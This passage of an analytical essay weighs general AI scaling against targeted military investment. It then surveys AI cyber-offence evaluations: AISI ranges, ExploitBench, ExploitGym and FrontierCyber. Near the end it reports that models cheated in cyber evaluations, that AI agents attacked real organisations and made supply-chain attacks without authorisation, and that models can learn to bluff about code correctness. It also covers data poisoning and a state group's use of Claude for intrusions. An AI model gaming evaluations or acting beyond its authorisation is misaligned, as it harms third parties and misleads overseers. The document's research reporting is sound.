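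Khlaaf and colleagues put more weight on security. Developers train commercial models on huge collections of web pages, so an enemy can plant harmful examples where developers will collect them. An attacker can also recover some of a model's training data by querying it, including personal information that could help an enemy watch or target people. Military engineers normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into a system during development. Nobody can supply that record for a model trained on much of the web and on feedback from workers whom the buyer cannot identify. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI separate from commercial models altogether.

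These are serious reasons for an army to avoid commercial models, but they don't show that the army would gain little from using them, since an insecure model can still be capable. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a foundation model built only for military use would still make errors and leak training data. They leave open whether it would be more accurate than a commercial model.

Khlaaf later applied the criticism to the Department of Defense's contracts for four frontier models. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she says the models would probably not meet the standards that armed forces usually set for critical systems, judging by public evaluation results. She adds that proper testing takes significantly longer than the timescale of these contracts. The news site DefenseScoop asked the department how it had vetted the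 models before awarding the contracts and did not get a full answer.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) offers a partial reply. It does not name Khlaaf, but it addresses a kind of study that she and her colleagues cite, in which off-the-shelf models escalate simulated international crises. It describes a counter-study in which simply telling a model to "be cautious" or to consider de-escalation significantly reduced this behaviour. This answers one complaint about unmodified models, but not the points about poisoned data or traceability. The article also agrees that the Defense Department often lacks the large, clean and secure datasets it needs.

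Separating military AI from commercial models would also have a drawback. According to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, the department's AI strategies "hinge on continued commercial innovation". Khlaaf and colleagues could fairly answer that this dependence is what worries them.

Steckler's finding that most American systems are narrow looks like better evidence, but it describes what the armed forces have managed to put into service, which may differ from what works best. Project Maven, for example, has only recently added frontier models to its image recognition. An organisation that takes years to adopt new technology will mostly use older kinds of AI even if newer kinds are better. So if integration is the bottleneck, the large number of narrow systems is weaker evidence that narrow models are better.

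The claim is most convincing where a model has to fit on a small drone. Reasoning models running on drones still decide far too slowly for battlefield use. Yet Steckler also reports that the detectors traditionally used on drones have roughly stopped improving on leading benchmarks. Distinguishing a destroyed tank from a working one may need a more sophisticated model. Developers are trying to combine images with language-based reasoning, but those systems remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. Small drones therefore rely mostly on narrow models today, though that could change if developers can shrink the general ones.

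### Integration as the bottleneck

The claim about integration has more support, including from people who expect much of the progress to come from general models. Part of that support comes from adoption-capacity theory, developed by Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military innovation and former Pentagon official. According to the theory, financial and organisational demands determine how an innovation spreads and who gains from it. The financial demands depend on what each unit costs and whether the technology is commercial or exclusively military. The organisational demands make an innovation hard to adopt if it disrupts what a force regards as its central task or threatens the status of an elite, such as fighter pilots.

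The theory's predictions depend on the kind of innovation. As CNAS (2010), a Washington think tank, put it, expensive innovations tend to "help the rich get richer", while those that require great organisational change can badly disrupt established powers, because existing routines become a burden and more nimble rivals overtake them.

Horowitz illustrates this with the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. The British were then the best in the world at using battleships, and at first they expected carriers to supply spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare. All three navies had access to the same basic invention, so the difference came from how they used it.

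In 2018 Horowitz thought his theory needed adapting for AI, because no armed force had yet used AI to make a major change in how it fought. He also left open where the important technology would come from. If military algorithms stayed close to civilian ones, he expected them to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between countries. If the most important uses came from defence research, he expected them to be harder to copy and early adopters to keep a larger lead. His theory therefore supports the importance of integration well, but it doesn't favour targeted research over general scaling.

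Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, makes a similar argument about economies. The fallacy is the belief that power shifts towards whichever country pioneers the most important inventions. Ding thinks it matters more which country spreads them widely. Before the First World War, the United States did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery, but it used machine tools in almost every branch of industry. As a result, by 1907 its factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as those in Britain or Germany. Steckler extends this reasoning from economic to military advantage.

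Ding and Dafoe's study of electricity in armed forces, *Engines of Power* (2021), is hard to reconcile with putting all the money into military projects. They expect AI to follow a similar course to electricity, whose effects were broad, took decades, and favoured armed forces that could draw on a strong civilian electrical industry. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its weak industry kept it from taking full advantage of electricity. It did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. A military project can evidently meet its own goals while the force as a whole falls behind.

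A strong civilian economy may not be enough either. Ding considers the United States well placed to spread AI through its economy. By his count, 159 American universities employ at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, is less confident about the military side. He argues that China has designed its institutions to move commercial techniques quickly into military use. If both are right, the United States could be better than China at spreading AI among companies but worse at getting it to soldiers.

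Dotterrer bases his own case for integration on how quickly AI ideas spread. He says open-weight models trail the best models by only about three months, and that frontier capabilities reach consumer-grade hardware within a year. If so, no army can keep a better algorithm to itself for long. Its advantage has to come from computing power in the field, engineers who can adapt a model to a military problem, and speed in putting the result into service. Dotterrer expects engineers to turn general models into tools for jobs such as logistics and target recognition, so his case doesn't require narrow models. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, likewise calls access to frontier models "only a necessary condition" for an operational edge.

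However, these arguments mostly explain why one country gains more than another, not why military AI improves at all. Suppose two armies use the same model, but one gets three times as much out of it because it has better data and training. If a new model then doubles what each army can do, all of the improvement comes from the model, even though the first army's lead is due entirely to integration. General scaling could therefore cause most of the progress even if integration decides who is ahead.

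### Could better models make integration cheaper?

People who favour general scaling can reasonably reply that general models can do much of the integration work. A coding model could write the software that connects two military databases, or sort and label old records. Users might also need less training on a system that takes instructions in plain English than on one with dozens of menus. In Ukraine, engineers spend hours making AI software run on hand-assembled, 3D-printed or mass-produced drones, and a strong coding model could plausibly shorten that work.

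Steckler reports that, according to one official, adding Anthropic's Claude to Maven streamlined operators' work and raised the number of targets processed each day from 1,000 to 5,000. This seems to support the reply, but it is a single account and not a controlled comparison. The figure also measures what operators gained once Claude was in the system, and offers little evidence of how much work the integration took.

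The counter-study from the Council on Foreign Relations article offers more modest support. If one extra instruction makes a model noticeably more cautious, some adaptation takes very little effort. But getting a cautious answer in a simulated crisis is very different from building a working connection to a classified network.

New models may also reach soldiers sooner for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as the Department of Defense's 30-day rule. If they do, changes in purchasing rules could be much of the reason. CNAS (2026) considers it possible for officials to have the same software as private customers.

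Frequent model releases can even add to the work. Dotterrer describes a "continuous adaptation challenge" in which engineers have to fit each generation to the limited hardware on ships, aircraft and forward bases. Testers may also have to repeat their work whenever the underlying model changes.

Better models could plausibly reduce several of Steckler's eight barriers, especially technical problems, paperwork and parts of testing and training. They seem less likely to help with a shortage of batteries, a committee protecting jobs at a shipyard, or a commander's legal responsibility for a strike. For the software part of the problem, the most useful evidence would be how many hours the same team needed to connect each successive model to the same military system.

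## The case that each depends on the other

On a third view, general scaling and targeted investment depend on each other. General models supply a base of knowledge and skill, and targeted work turns it into something an armed force can use. Training a weak model for military work achieves little, and most of a strong model's ability goes unused if nobody adapts it. One argument for this view draws on how models learn by practice, and another on the history of electricity in armed forces.

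### Practice helps only a model that sometimes succeeds

The book *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model has to discover for itself how to reach the answer. It must therefore succeed at least occasionally before practice can help.

In GRPO, a common training method that *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If one attempt earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt is above average and gets reinforced. If they all earn 0, the average is also 0, so training has nothing to reinforce.

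Suppose a navy wants a model to find a certain kind of flaw in ships' control software and can pay for 10,000 attempts (an invented number).

| Starting success rate | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts | Attempts needed for 100 expected successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

With the weaker model, the navy has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes and learning nothing for its money. With the stronger model, it has plenty of successes to reinforce. On this account, general scaling raises the initial success rate, and targeted training then makes occasional successes reliable.

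Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what happens when a model starts with a success rate of zero. They gave a small language model a map with ten branches of ten points each and asked for the path from the centre to a named end point. The model never got it right, and all four training methods they tried failed to teach it, including three that were more elaborate and meant to give it more to learn from. On an easier map, with three branches of three points each, the model started with about 20% success and all four methods worked.

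They also found that adding easier problems to the training could get around the barrier. When half the training problems were maps with five branches of five points, the model eventually learned to solve the hard ones too. The choice of easier problems mattered a lot, because maps with only two branches taught the model to explore two branches and then guess, which was useless on a map with ten. So well-designed exercises can partly make up for a weak base model, provided the model can already do the easier ones. This weakens any claim that an army must wait for the next frontier model.

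Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes two reasons why a model may never succeed at a task. It may lack a required skill, or it may have every skill but be unable to combine them. For instance, a model might know how to scan a network, read its software and write code that exploits a flaw, but never do all three in one attempt. In Qu's experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models that performed every step reliably still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. Reinforcement learning became effective after the models were given a modest number of worked examples of the whole task. A defence ministry could pay for such examples, so targeted work can also raise the starting rate.

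Targeted military training also depends on the base model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning adds new ability only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Military practice problems would therefore go out of date as base models improve, because some would become too easy to teach anything and others that had been too hard would become useful.

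*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) cites work arguing that a model must reach a minimum capability before reinforcement learning improves it. But Qu also describes experiments in which reinforcement learning substantially improved the reasoning of models taken from relatively early in pretraining. If a task needs only a fixed minimum that open-weight models have already passed, further scaling adds little and the remaining progress comes from targeted work. Targeted work will still depend on scaling if harder military tasks keep requiring better base models. Which case applies probably varies by task.

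The mechanism doesn't apply to everything armies call AI. A model that detects vehicles in drone video learns from images that people have already labelled. Because each image comes with the right answer, the model doesn't need to find right answers by chance early in training.

### Which military tasks a program can check

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five areas where a program can check for success: mathematics, computer code, formal logic, factual questions and games. Several military tasks are similar enough for the same method to work.

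| Military task | What a program can check | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing software | Whether the code runs and passes its tests | Faults that the tests don't reach |
| Breaking into a cyber range | Whether the attacker reached a hidden file | Whether a real defender would have noticed |
| Classifying reports of cyberattacks | Whether the labels match the reference answer | Errors in the reference answer |
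| Fighting a simulated engagement | Who won and what each side lost | Differences between the simulation and war |
| Writing a campaign plan | Whether fuel, distances and timings add up | Whether the plan would work against a thinking enemy |
| Judging an enemy's intent | Almost nothing at the time | Most of what matters |

Hacking fits the method well, and one hypothesis is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview owes its cyber skill to this kind of practice. Some intelligence work fits too. *Minerva* (2026) trains models to analyse reports of cyberattacks, where many answers are standard labels for the attacker's techniques. Its checker gives full marks for an exact match on some questions and partial credit on others, such as when the model names the right technique but the wrong variant.

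Even in software, *Honesty Is a Race* points out, a test can show that a program is wrong but can't show that it is right. A model rewarded for calling a program correct when the tests find no fault is therefore also rewarded when they miss one, and it may learn to bluff. Network defence has the same problem, because a successful break-in proves that a network was vulnerable, but failed attempts don't prove that it is safe. Automatic checks may therefore be better for training models to attack networks than for training them to certify defences.

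A simulated engagement produces a clear winner, and a model that fights copies of itself will always see some wins, which avoids the zero-reward problem. But the model learns to win in the simulator, which differs from real operations. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which proposes an AI system for evaluating and generating tactical plans, calls this difference the "sim-to-real" gap. It notes that most earlier work trained models on the pixels of the simulation's display, which a unit in the field does not have.

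A campaign plan is much harder to score, since each campaign happens once and nobody sees how the rejected plans would have gone. Developers can train a second model to do the scoring. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses one that scores answers to open-ended civilian tasks from −5 to 5. An army could train such a model on officers' grades, but the planning model would then learn to write plans that officers like, and would pick up any mistakes the officers share.

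Judgments of intent are even harder to test. Historians sometimes learn decades later what a government meant to do, so a developer could build a test from old crises. But there would be few such cases, and the model's training data may already include how they ended. Fine-tuning on military documents might teach a model to write like a staff officer, but it would not give developers a way to measure whether the model judges intent correctly.

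### Electricity as a precedent

Ding and Dafoe argue that this dependence operates on a much larger scale. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, an economists' term for inventions such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Such technologies keep improving, spread to many uses, and deliver their full benefits only when related technologies change too. For example, replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main productivity gains came later, when factories gave each machine its own motor.

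Electricity had broad military effects, which people predicted badly. It gave armed forces searchlights, radio and instruments that let a battleship aim its heavy guns together, but inventors and magazines had expected electric rays that would destroy armies. Even Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer who did much to electrify the navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

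The effects also arrived slowly. Ding and Dafoe date the demonstration of radio waves to 1888 and the British fleet's first wireless telegraphs to 1900, but Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899, but without a targeted effort it took about 15 years to integrate the technology fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

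Armed forces also had to follow civilian industry. American coastal forts ran on direct current while civilian companies were moving to alternating current, and the military eventually adopted the civilian standard because separate systems were too costly. The military struggled to keep its electricians. Before the First World War, a US Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

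Russia had the opposite problem, with military effort but a weak civilian base. Its armed forces sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised electrical companies. They achieved isolated successes, such as electric mines that Japan sent a delegation to study in 1877. But Russian industry depended on foreign suppliers for parts such as high-voltage transformers, and could not make them when war cut off imports. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans obtained detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

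Ding and Dafoe compare Russia's submarines with Britain's to check whether Russia was behind in everything. The gap in submarines was much smaller. Russia's Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there over the war. Building good submarines took a fairly small group of specialists, which a determined navy could assemble without a strong civilian industry.

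This comparison narrows the theory, suggesting that armed forces depend on civilian industry for technologies with many uses, while targeted investment can succeed alone on a technology with a narrow use. Ding and Dafoe accept in their 2021 draft that some specialised military AI has few links to the commercial world. A small detector for tanks looks more like the submarine, while a command system built on a commercial language model looks more like electricity. Even the submarines were not fully independent, since Russia relied on Germany for their diesel-electric engines.

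### Where the analogy is strong and where it is weak

Language models most resemble electricity in needing to be adapted to each use. They already have many military uses, civilian companies lead their development, and each use needs its own data, software and training. Ding and Dafoe expect armed forces to gain more from a wide supply of ordinary AI engineers than from star researchers, because engineers have to adapt general models to each job.

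The comparison with electricity is weaker on timing. Ding and Dafoe say that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They acknowledge in their draft that adoption may be getting faster in general. A navy had to rewire its ships to use electricity, but it can give a new model to thousands of staff officers over an existing network. Early military use of AI does not refute the forecast, though. French forces used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870, decades before electricity changed how navies fought.

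Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, agrees that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies gradually, but argues that AI could also be a revolutionary technology. Electric motors could not do the work of integrating themselves into factories, so if coding models take over much of that work for AI, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to how long adoption takes.

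Critics also disagree about who benefits. The political scientist Daniel Drezner expects general-purpose technologies to narrow the gaps between countries, as Horowitz did for military AI that stays close to civilian AI. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one dynamo is not the same as electrifying an army. Their reply still applies to AI, but Drezner's argument is stronger for AI than it was for electricity because anyone can copy an open-weight model almost for free.

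According to IET's *Book review*, Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie object in *The New Fire* that people have learned to use electricity safely, cheaply and for the general good, which cannot yet be said of AI. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it does little to weaken Ding and Dafoe's comparison, which is with the electricity of 1900 rather than today's.

More fundamentally, the theory rests on one detailed case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge. Some economic historians even doubt that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category.

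### Telling dependence from compromise

The claim that scaling and targeted investment depend on each other is more specific than the claim that both matter, because it predicts that the same military training will add more to a stronger model. To test this, a team could measure an old and a new general model on a military task, give both the same training, and measure them again. The scores below are invented to show what each view predicts.

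| View | Old model | Old model, trained | New model | New model, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General scaling | 10% | 12% | 50% | 52% |
| Targeted investment | 10% | 50% | 12% | 52% |
| Both help, independently | 10% | 30% | 32% | 52% |
| Each depends on the other | 10% | 14% | 16% | 52% |

All four rows start at 10% and end at 52%, so comparing last year's unadapted model with this year's adapted one can't distinguish between the rows, but the two middle columns can. Training adds 20 points to either model if the sources of progress are independent, but 4 points to the old model and 36 to the new one if they depend on each other. The task has to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, since training can add at most 5 points to a model that already scores 95%.

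Civilian experiments partly support the bottom row. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) applied the same training to models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. When the models were rewarded only for complete success, the smallest struggled to make early progress while the largest improved rapidly, and the performance gaps widened during training. But *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that, in mathematical reasoning, the extra learning efficiency from a larger model shrinks as models grow. Dependence could therefore be strong among small models and much weaker near the frontier. Nobody has published the equivalent military experiment at that scale.

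The view also predicts that if frontier models stopped improving, the gains from military training would eventually stall, once the remaining tasks were too hard for the model ever to get right. A new base model should then restart progress, even with exercises that had taught the old model nothing. If targeted investment were enough by itself, more money and better exercises would end the stall without a new model.

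Another prediction is that the same budget and base model will produce much more progress in hacking than in campaign planning, because a program can score hacking attempts but not campaign plans.

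## How well general models now perform in cyber operations

If models improve fastest at tasks where a program can check their work, they should be much better at hacking than at most other military tasks. The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 and mostly tests commercial frontier models. Its tests measure what those models can do but provide little evidence of how they learned to do it.

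### From single puzzles to whole networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

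No model could complete an expert-level cyber task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported 71.4% for that model and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 4.4 points below Mythos Preview's earlier score. Differences of a few points between leading models therefore mean little.

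Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these tasks also lack realism and represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges.

One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish the attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

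A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Both are versions of the same model, so a list of release dates would not show this improvement.

The scores also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the compute used during an attempt raised performance by a roughly constant amount, with no plateau up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A state could afford far more compute and might get better results from the same model than the published scores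 suggest.

Some scores may also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a tester who misses the cheating will credit the model with a skill it didn't use.

### How fast the skill is growing

AISI measures progress by the length of the narrow tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's results, it calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This time horizon was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

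AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, at which the horizon grows almost threefold in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, at which the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year.

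Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take nearly two years. But Mythos Preview, released about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks of roughly eight hours or more on every attempt.

Six tasks are too few to establish a new rate. The longest is only 12 hours, so the tests can't show where the new models would start to fail. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable, and it has found that raising such caps changes how fast the leading models appear to improve. The earlier estimate is more reliable, since leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, using results from METR, a non-profit research organisation.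 There is therefore good reason to believe that the skill grew quickly, but the exact rate since April 2026 is much less certain.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

To take advantage of a flaw in a program, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do what the attacker wants. A model may be able to crash a web browser, for example, but not take control of it. Earlier benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) usually gave credit for demonstrating the flaw. Two benchmarks from 2026 test the more difficult step of writing an exploit.

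ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 already repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and Google's repair. A program then checks how far the model gets, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code. Full success is like taking over a browser tab, which is less than taking over the computer.

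Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws over two rounds of three trials. They work for Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves, but the benchmark's creators verified the results and transcripts. No other model achieved full code execution even once with the same harness. Every model could trigger the flaws, so the models differed in their ability to exploit them.

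ExploitGym is broader, covering 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux operating system's core and many other programs. University researchers designed the benchmark and its methods, and companies provided feedback and access to their models, according to *ExploitGym* (2026). Each model had two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%) and Opus 4.6 on 15 (under 2%). The totals rise to 226 and 36 if attacks through other flaws also count. These runs had some standard protections switched off, so the results are weaker evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected software.

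OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score is less decisive than it looks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the benchmark supplies the flaws and that the score combines five attempts at each one. OpenAI also warns that Astra may have encountered some of these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed with the assigned flaw but got in using a different one it recalled.

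Astra scored 39.0% on a set of flaws from June to August 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. This set better shows how Astra handles unfamiliar material. The drop may be partly because Astra remembered some of the older flaws, but the newer flaws may also be harder. Even so, 39% is impressive, since models released in early 2026 could barely write such exploits.

### Harder targets since September 2026

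Tests with planted weaknesses are easier to build, but they guarantee that there is something to find. The security company Irregular avoids this in FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on the company's tests with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several previously unreported flaws, including one in the latest release of a widely used database.

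Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any Elite challenges. Sol had done slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the labels below Elite are a poor guide to what models find difficult.

AISI has also built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The network has strong security controls and no planted route through them. AISI spent five months on the range, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

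On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and that an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth. The typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

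| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | None solved | 11 of 11 |
| FrontierCyber, real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| ExploitGym, writing exploits | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| CyScenarioBench, Irregular's long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular's short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
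| Irregular's short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve it. That is a fair judgement of the models' skill, but the test was easier than AISI intended because a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than they should have had. AISI also turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work.

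### What a military operation adds

AISI's ranges have no human defenders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected computers. In The Last Ones, models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Each failed attempt against a real target may warn the defender, so a success rate of 3 in 10 is less useful outside the laboratory.

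In Irregular's results, Astra improved on Sol in almost every kind of test but stayed level in evasion. The evidence is thin, because Irregular has only 22 short tasks in total, but a force would badly need evasion against a watchful enemy. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

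An attacker doesn't need stealth if it can act faster than the defenders. An attack that takes fifteen hours gives an alert team plenty of time to respond, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours, and at three in the morning there may be no defenders on duty.

Access is another obstacle. An air-defence network may have no connection to the internet, in which case an attacker needs a spy, a supplier or some other way in before the model can start. AISI's existing ranges begin after the attacker has gained access. It plans to test Zero Energy from outside the network as well, which should show how much of the access problem the models can handle. Weapons may also run on unusual software that outsiders can't obtain, while FrontierCyber uses off-the-shelf products. Even against those products, Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against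 fully hardened targets".

This objection is weaker for the many ordinary systems that armed forces depend on. Soldiers need railways, ports, fuel and contractors, and a shipping company's network may look much more like The Last Ones than like a missile battery. Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. Models may also be able to attack industrial equipment. SecurityWeek reports that in the consultancy Booz Allen's laboratory, AI models starting from the edge of a network reached an industrial control system and met every objective in eight scenarios.

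Breaking in is also only part of what a commander needs. Suppose an air force wants to shut down a radar station at 2:10 a.m. for 40 minutes while its aircraft pass. It has to learn which computer controls the radar, get into it weeks earlier without anyone noticing, and be sure the attack will work on the night. If the station fails at 1:30, the enemy has time to repair it. If the attack spreads to a hospital, the commander has to answer for that. A range usually tests whether the model reached its goal, regardless of when.

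Reliability is one area where the tests are encouraging for an attacker. An operation may allow only one attempt, so a dependable exploit is far more useful than an erratic one. On one ExploitBench flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the plan behind that exploit with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

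General models seem to do worse at restraint. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack through the supply chain, meaning software or suppliers that the intended target relies on. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Unlike some criminals, armed forces have to care which victims an attack reaches, so these models may need more supervision as they become better at hacking.

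### Espionage needs less

Spying avoids several of these difficulties. A spy agency can try many organisations and keep whatever it gets. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an air force that needs to get into one particular radar station has only that 10% chance, while a spy agency that tries 30 targets has about a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only at a handful of important decisions. The group had built its own software around Anthropic's commercial coding product,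 so the model doing this work was an ordinary civilian one.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this account. Anthropic published no technical traces that other defenders could use to check it, which outside security researchers criticised. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own. The company also had to correct its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. Warnings about powerful AI attacks also advertise an AI company's product, even if they are sincere.

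Anthropic admitted that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, which makes its account look less like advertising. The account is much more convincing as evidence that a general model can do a large amount of routine intrusion work under human direction than as a measure of how little the people did.

Later cases make the general claim easier to believe. Microsoft has linked hackers from China and North Korea to ARTEX, a freely available tool that uses a language model to run attacks largely on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also names Iran and Russia as countries whose hackers have used advanced AI agents. Open-weight models are only months behind the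 most advanced models, so such groups may soon not need an account with an American company.

The European Commission also confirmed in November 2026 that an attacker had used AI tools against its systems. The Commission itself took several applications offline as a precaution, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). It had found no evidence of a breach of staff data and named no culprit. Canada took an export-control system offline for a few days after a breach that officials suspect involved AI. Both attacks caused disruption, but neither is evidence that an attacker can produce a chosen effect at a chosen time.

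They also did not necessarily require new methods. Canadian officials said that many of the techniques and weaknesses were well known and that AI let attackers find and use them more quickly. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports a speech in which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a similar point about AI attacks in general. Zero Energy is a partial exception, because AISI saw both Astra models carry out original security research there.

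### Defenders have the easiest access

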